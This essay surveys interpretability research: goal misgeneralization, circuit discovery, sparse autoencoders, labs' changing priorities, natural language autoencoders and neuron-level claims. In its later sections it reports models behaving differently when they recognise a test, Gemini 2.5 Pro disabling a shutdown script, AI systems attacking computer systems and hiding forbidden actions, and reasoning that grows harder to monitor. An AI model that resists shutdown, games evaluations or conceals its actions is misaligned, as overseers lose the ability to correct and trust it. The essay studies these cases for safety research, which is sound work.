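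The readable coin feature in Hilton's network showed that the network could detect coins in ordinary levels and that the detector affected the value estimate. But the value function helps to train the policy and doesn't choose the moves, so a feature can raise the estimate without making the agent seek what it detects. The coin and the end of the level also always appeared together, so evidence from ordinary levels fitted both explanations of the agent's behaviour. Even deleting the coin direction might not have shown which explanation was right, because an agent that seeks coins by running right until it sees one could still have finished the ordinary levels without that direction.

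When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents became much more likely to go for a moved coin, and randomizing it in more levels helped further. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an independent replication, spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for agents to follow them anywhere. In mazes, by contrast, agents trained to find cheese in the top right corner kept relying on its location until the region where it could appear was quite large.

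The 100,000 levels varied in layout, which evidently taught the agents to handle obstacles, but the coin was always at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues write that "diversity of a different sort is needed". They found a similar ambiguity when they trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. This supports Hilton and colleagues' suggestion that diversity has to be judged against what the task requires. However, the experiments measured the agents' behavior and didn't test whether placing the coin randomly made their coin detectors easier to interpret.

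### Different circuits for rare and common words

The choice of inputs also affects which circuit a search finds. If two sets of prompts lead to different circuits, the network may use two mechanisms, or the search may have found different parts of the same one.

To find out which, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 2026) varied only how common the words were, keeping the task and search method the same. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five again. The model has to predict the target, the kind of copying that induction heads do. They sorted words into four bands by frequency in the models' training text, matched the bands for word length, and added a control set that reflects natural frequencies. Three runs for each of the five word sets on each of five Pythia models produced 75 circuits.

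Their search, called ACDC, goes through the connections between attention heads and blocks of units. It replaces each connection's signal with the one from a scrambled prompt, and discards the connection if the model's output hardly changes. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections the circuits share by the number that appear in at least one of them.

| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Help to other bands, relative to own band |
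|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81% |
| Pythia 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 93% |
| Pythia 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% |
| Pythia 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% |

At first, the circuits seemed specialised. In every model, circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. In the four larger models, rarer words also had larger circuits. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words were 92.1% accurate on common words, but circuits for common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones.

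The last column of the table suggests that the connections found for only one band are not specialised for it. When the researchers added them to the connections found for all five sets of words, they helped with the other bands almost as much as with their own. In models above 70M, the connections found for at least three of the five sets recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. The researchers also copied the model's internal activity from one prompt to another, both within and across bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied prompt at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the bands matched.

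Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the circuits differ but show no reliable sign of using different mechanisms. A network often has several routes for doing the same job, and small differences between prompts can determine which ones the search keeps. Even three searches on words from the same band agreed on only 21–27% of the connections in the largest model, yet the resulting circuits worked about equally well on each other's prompts.

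These tests might have been too weak to detect a second mechanism, so the researchers built a task that needs two. A cue indicated whether small transformers should copy a word from the prompt or give a memorised answer. In six models, switching off attention heads damaged only the copying, and switching off blocks of units damaged only the memorised answers. Using the same search and tests, the researchers found a clear difference between the circuits for the two rules, which overlapped by only 0.211. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

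The negative result is limited because the method can't detect specialisation inside a head or at particular positions in the text. Frequency also had one real effect, since the models settled on rare words in later layers than on common ones. In a smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement, circuits from different frequency bands again largely worked on each other's words, but rare words no longer led to larger circuits.

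The study also shows that a common way of testing circuits can make an incomplete circuit look almost complete. Most earlier work, including the study of Mary and John, kept whole components and therefore all their outgoing connections. When Bayat Makou and colleagues did this with the connections shared by all five sets, accuracy was 22 to 85 percentage points higher than when they kept only the connections the search had chosen.

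### One circuit for two mechanisms

The opposite mistake is possible too. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, deliberately mixed different tasks before searching for a circuit. One mixture combined addition with questions about which object is in which box. The researchers scored each circuit C by

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

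where m is the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one, G is the full model and ∅ is the model with the whole circuit removed. A score of 1 matches the full model. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, using the 5% of connections that a search method ranked highest.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
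| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixture works on both tasks, but it is mostly the two single-task circuits combined. Of its connections, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the boxes circuit, and 2% in neither. A good faithfulness score therefore doesn't show that a circuit is one mechanism.

Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They made 32 variants of four tasks, for example by adding a third person to the sentence about Mary and John, and compared 136 pairs of circuits across three models. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other's prompts. In 86, only one of the two did, and in seven, neither did. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a circuit for finding the first object in a list scored 0.93 on its own prompts but 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

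The seven pairs are the best evidence for different mechanisms within one task. The 86 pairs with one-sided transfer are much weaker evidence, because a larger circuit can work on more prompts than a smaller one even when both use the same mechanism. In Pythia 1.4B, the circuits for rare and common words transferred in only one direction, although every other test there suggested a single mechanism.

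Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts before searching for circuits, to avoid merging different mechanisms. Their method estimates which connections matter for each prompt, groups prompts with similar patterns, and finds a circuit for each group. It completely separated different tasks and largely separated the variants in the seven difficult pairs. For four of these pairs, the resulting circuits clearly covered different variants, while random groups showed a boundary in two. For the other 129 pairs, the method wasn't consistently better than random grouping. The researchers also gave it the correct number of variants in these tests, which someone with an unfamiliar data set wouldn't know. The groups are best treated as guesses to test by trying each circuit on the other group's prompts.

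### What typical inputs can support

No simplified explanation can match a network on every possible mix of inputs. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) proves a version of this. Suppose an explanation's loss is within ε₀ of the network's on typical inputs, but at least δ higher on some rare kind of input. If the rare kind grows to a share λ of the inputs, the explanation's extra loss is at least λδ − ε₀. With ε₀ = 0.01 and δ = 0.5, the extra loss is at least 0.1 once the rare kind makes up 22% of the inputs. The explanation was just as wrong about these inputs before, but they were too rare to affect the average much.

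Experiments have found that explanations can fit a network less well when its inputs change. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), researchers took transformers trained on balanced brackets and on code and simplified them by reducing or clustering their internal activity. The simplified versions matched the originals well on familiar kinds of input and less well on new ones. In some cases the original handled new inputs that the simplified version failed on, but in others the simplified version did better. In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026), the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder for a small network grew steadily as the inputs became less like the autoencoder's training data.

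Biderman and colleagues propose testing explanations on inputs where the supposed mechanism should still work but the likely shortcuts should fail. A level with the coin moved is such an input. A larger random sample of ordinary levels wouldn't have helped, because the coin is always at the far right in them. Someone has to think of the rival explanation first, then make an input for which the two explanations predict different behavior.

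Without such a test, a researcher can still describe what a part responds to on typical inputs and how changing it affects the network on those inputs. If the inputs are sampled in realistic proportions, the researcher can also estimate how often the description will fail in ordinary use. For the coin direction, this evidence supports the claim that it responds to coins in ordinary levels and raises the value estimate, but not the claim that the agent wants the coin.

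## What laboratories found when they applied these methods to frontier models

Frontier models, the most capable models at any given time, learn from more varied data than any other networks. If varied data produces parts that people can understand, these models should have many such parts, and the companies that build them have the access and money to look for them. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both set out to reverse-engineer language models completely, and both have since turned to other priorities.

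The laboratories' experience is weaker evidence than an experiment. Nobody trains a second frontier model on narrow data for comparison, and frontier models differ from smaller ones in size, architecture and later training as well as in data. The laboratories also judge a method by whether it solves a problem they have. A method can do this without anyone understanding any of the model's parts, and a part that is easy to understand may be useless for the problem.

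### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether that work had produced something useful. They reasoned that a major advance should already make some practical task easier, and chose the task of detecting harmful user requests. They ran the test on Gemma 2 9B, an open model far smaller than frontier models.

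The team compared linear probes, fitted to all the activity in one layer, with classifiers that could use only one or a few entries from an autoencoder's dictionary. They expected the second kind to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier that uses only a handful of meaningful entries is less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples. They trained both kinds on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 unfamiliar ones from other sources. The unfamiliar prompts included new jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's refusals, and harmless requests that look harmful, such as an instruction to list synonyms for the words in a dangerous question.

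The linear probe ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one about 99.9% of the time, even on the unfamiliar set. No single dictionary entry could fit the training examples. About twenty entries together fit them and also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar set. Training the autoencoders further on chat transcripts closed only about half the gap between single entries and the probe.

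Some of the loss arose because the autoencoder copied the model's activity imperfectly. On a scale where 1 is a perfect score, a probe trained on the copy scored only 0.002 lower than one trained on the original for familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower for unfamiliar ones.

Smith and colleagues are unsure why their prediction failed. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would work poorly. The autoencoder may also have missed some of the right concepts or learned them badly, which would be a fault in the tool rather than the network. They suspect a mixture of the two. The probe's success doesn't show which explanation is right, because the probe was trained on labelled examples of what to detect. Its direction could blend dozens of concepts, and the model might not use that direction at all.

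The autoencoders were more helpful for finding things nobody was looking for. One of the entries that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and the team realised that only its harmless examples contained questions. The team removed such differences before the final comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports that simple methods can also catch flaws like this. Autoencoders sometimes did better on individual data sets, but adding them to a set of simple methods did not consistently improve results. Smith and colleagues also mention a study of biology-related misuse in which autoencoders had a slight advantage.

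The team also found a problem with the usual way of reporting how readable a dictionary is. Suppose 96,000 of a dictionary's 100,000 entries each respond to one two-word phrase, and the other 4,000 are unreadable but reproduce nearly all of the model's activity. The average entry would look very clear, although almost everything active at any moment would be unreadable. Smith and colleagues recommend weighting each entry by how often it is active. Many surveys of features draw entries at random without such weights, so they may overstate how much of a model's activity people can read.

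After these results, the team stopped giving priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders. It kept them as a tool for exploring puzzling behaviour.

### Why two laboratories changed direction

In December 2025, the team also gave up its aim of reverse-engineering whole networks. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives several reasons. Progress had been disappointing. The reconstruction error of learned dictionaries showed no sign of disappearing, and ablations were hard to interpret because networks can compensate for missing parts. Models built to be readable were still far too expensive at frontier scale. A modern model may also write pages of reasoning and use other software before it answers, with some randomness at every token, and most existing methods do not handle this well.

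The team now starts from a safety problem, picks a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first. It wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and particularly values work that would help if artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) arrived in two to five years. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had already described a more modest goal in a July 2025 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin. He said that picking up 90% of the concepts a model is using, 90% of the time, should be a real help if other techniques fill the gaps.

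Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later. The team had mainly tried to break models into understandable components and describe how these interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that it now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and researchers needed to find out why. Newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey adds that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is going better.

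Most of these reasons are about time, and are weak evidence about whether individual parts make sense. A laboratory could sensibly refuse to explain every unit in a model even if every unit were understandable. If a model had a million units and someone could correctly explain each one in a minute, the job would take that person more than eight years of full-time work. By then the company would have replaced the model many times, and the explanations would still not describe how the units work together.

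Google DeepMind's team thinks that networks contain some legible structure, which reflects the main influences on behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. It credits the field's successes to the legible structure and reports little progress on the rest. This is an impression from experience, and the team doesn't claim that the messy part is impossible to understand. It observes that larger autoencoders pick up concepts that smaller ones had left in the reconstruction error, so at least some of what the smaller ones miss can probably be understood. It also can't rule out that reverse-engineering would succeed with more time and money.

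### Turning activity into text

One of the tools that Anthropic now favours is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

h → z → ĥ

The verbaliser receives the list of activations h for one token at one layer and writes a short text z. The reconstructor receives only this text and outputs an estimate, ĥ, of the original list. Training rewards the pair when ĥ is close to h. The text is already in English, whereas someone still has to label the entries of a sparse autoencoder.

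Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried the method on three Claude models and found that the texts became more informative during training. For example, the texts could reveal a user's likely occupation when the conversation contained clues. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the texts also indicated that the model sometimes took a situation to be a test without stating this in its output, and the researchers supported this with other methods. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to conceal a secret word. They had the verbaliser describe the difference between each model's activations and those of the original model, and recovered the word in most cases.

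But the training doesn't require the text to be true. If the verbaliser wrote "submarine" whenever the model was unsure of a date, and the reconstructor learned to treat "submarine" as a sign of uncertainty, the reconstruction could be excellent even though the explanation was nonsense. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue more generally in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does.

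Invented details are also a problem in practice. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the texts make false claims about what the model has just read, and that the rate of false claims doesn't fall with training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that unsupported details increase even as the texts become more useful for predicting behaviour. It also reports that training the verbaliser on the whole range of activations that would fit a text limits the increase. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on tools that produce text, but Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

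Local analysis follows one part of the network across all inputs, while the verbaliser describes everything at one layer and one token, for one input. Even if a description such as "the user is probably a nurse" is true of the activation, a researcher still doesn't know which units carry that information, what else they respond to, or whether later layers use it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) checks the claims in such descriptions one by one, but only for whether they are true of the activation, and doesn't examine the model's later computation.

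The Jacobian lens, another Anthropic tool, comes a little closer to showing what activity does. It bases its translations on the average effect of a layer's activity on what comes later, measured over many positions in many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that sorts activations into clusters and mostly discards those that give poor translations. The improved version still translates a whole layer's activity at once, so it doesn't isolate the role of any one part.

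These tools could therefore work well on a network in which no individual unit or direction made sense, so their success isn't evidence for or against the diversity hypothesis. It does suggest that broadly trained models represent many things people have words for, although a tool that can only output words will tend to give that impression.

### A test that a model recognised

One direction did help to answer the question of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in general or only when it was being tested. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on the model before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. Google DeepMind recounts that the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. The 0% could therefore have reflected either possibility.

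Lindsey's team computed a direction for the model's awareness of being tested by comparing its activations on a single pair of contrasting prompts. The team then subtracted this direction from the model's activations and repeated the tests. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%, so the earlier result had been too favourable.

Subtracting the direction could in principle have caused the bad behaviour, if the direction also contained concepts related to misalignment. Google DeepMind doesn't think this happened but says it is important to check. It also reports that several directions stopped the model from writing about being tested without leading it to attempt blackmail, one of the behaviours under study. The choice of direction therefore matters, and a team that kept trying directions until the model misbehaved could easily reach a false conclusion.

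The researchers understood very little of how the model recognised tests, but they didn't need to understand it to manipulate it. Sparse autoencoders gave them no better direction than the pair of prompts did. The team built the direction for this purpose, so the case shows only that the model distinguishes tests from other situations in a way people can manipulate. Local analysis would require knowing what the direction responds to across ordinary inputs, which the case doesn't show.

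### A model that wouldn't shut down

Google DeepMind investigated another alarming behaviour, apparent self-preservation in Gemini 2.5 Pro, without looking inside the model. The model was solving a series of maths problems on a computer and had been warned that asking for the next problem could lead to a shutdown. It sometimes prevented this by disabling a script called shutdown.sh, even when the instructions explicitly asked it to allow the shutdown.

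The researchers first read the model's written reasoning. It suggested that the model was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown, since it couldn't do both, and that it sometimes gave priority to the problems. They changed the instructions to make clear that the shutdown came first, and the model then complied every time. They stopped there because the simple methods had worked and more complicated ones would have taken a lot of resources.

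Nobody looked for a direction that would settle this question, so the case isn't evidence that the relevant parts were unreadable. The explanation may not cover other models, since the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instructions. The approach also depends on models writing down the reasoning that matters, and Lindsey is concerned that they increasingly don't.

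### The case for complete accounts

Readers criticised Google DeepMind's change of direction for opposite reasons in the online discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. A long-standing sceptic called the failure of the ambitious programme foreseeable. Another commenter thought the team was giving up on the kind of science that matters most. This commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have achieved less if they had considered only plans that might work within ten years. A third replied that nearly all progress comes from incremental work.

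*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects more specifically that if researchers keep only the methods that beat simple alternatives on a practical task, they will keep whatever improves the score, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. Google DeepMind answers that a task can test understanding directly, for example by having researchers try to discover a goal that others have planted in a model. The team also agrees that part of the field should follow its curiosity, but expects too many researchers to do so because they enjoy it. I think this answer works for understanding that soon leads to a prediction, but less well for a theory that might need a decade to predict anything.

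The most optimistic case for the ambitious programme comes from Nick Cammarata, who helped discover the curve detectors and now works at the start-up Goodfire. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying or working with the company in 2026. Cammarata's informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, from October 2026, argues that researchers were wrong to give up on individual neurons. He also withdraws his best-known example of superposition, the car detector in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread its signal over several dog units. He now says that later layers never read that combination of units.

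He blames InceptionV1's confusing late layers mainly on its architecture. When he and Olah first studied the network, they found almost no interpretable units in its last layer. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and the same varied training photographs, he judges 99–100% of the units in that layer easy to interpret. If this holds up, it is a serious problem for the view that data makes the main difference, because varied data was not enough before the improvements.

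Cammarata makes similar claims about language models. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, which counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, about 90% had one main function, another 7% had two related ones, and only 2–4% remained unexplained. He reports similar results for models with trillions of weights. He thinks many apparently unrelated responses developed gradually. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

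These percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the researcher includes, as Cammarata acknowledges. The standard can also be generous, since someone who hadn't followed the training of the "do it yourself" neuron might reasonably call it polysemantic. The arithmetic units in Llama 3 8B show that even a correct label for every neuron would not be a complete account of the network.

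Still, Cammarata's results weaken the argument that complete accounts would take too long. He wants AI agents to run the experiments, and thousands of agents could produce a million one-minute explanations far faster than one person could. Some of the work might also be unnecessary. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises a related Goodfire result, in which removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a model raised its loss by only 2.9%. But large models improve so slowly with extra computing power that a few per cent of loss can represent a lot of training.

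According to the same essay, the field set out to explain and predict harmful behaviour in situations nobody had foreseen. Average loss on ordinary text is a poor guide to how a model will behave in those situations.
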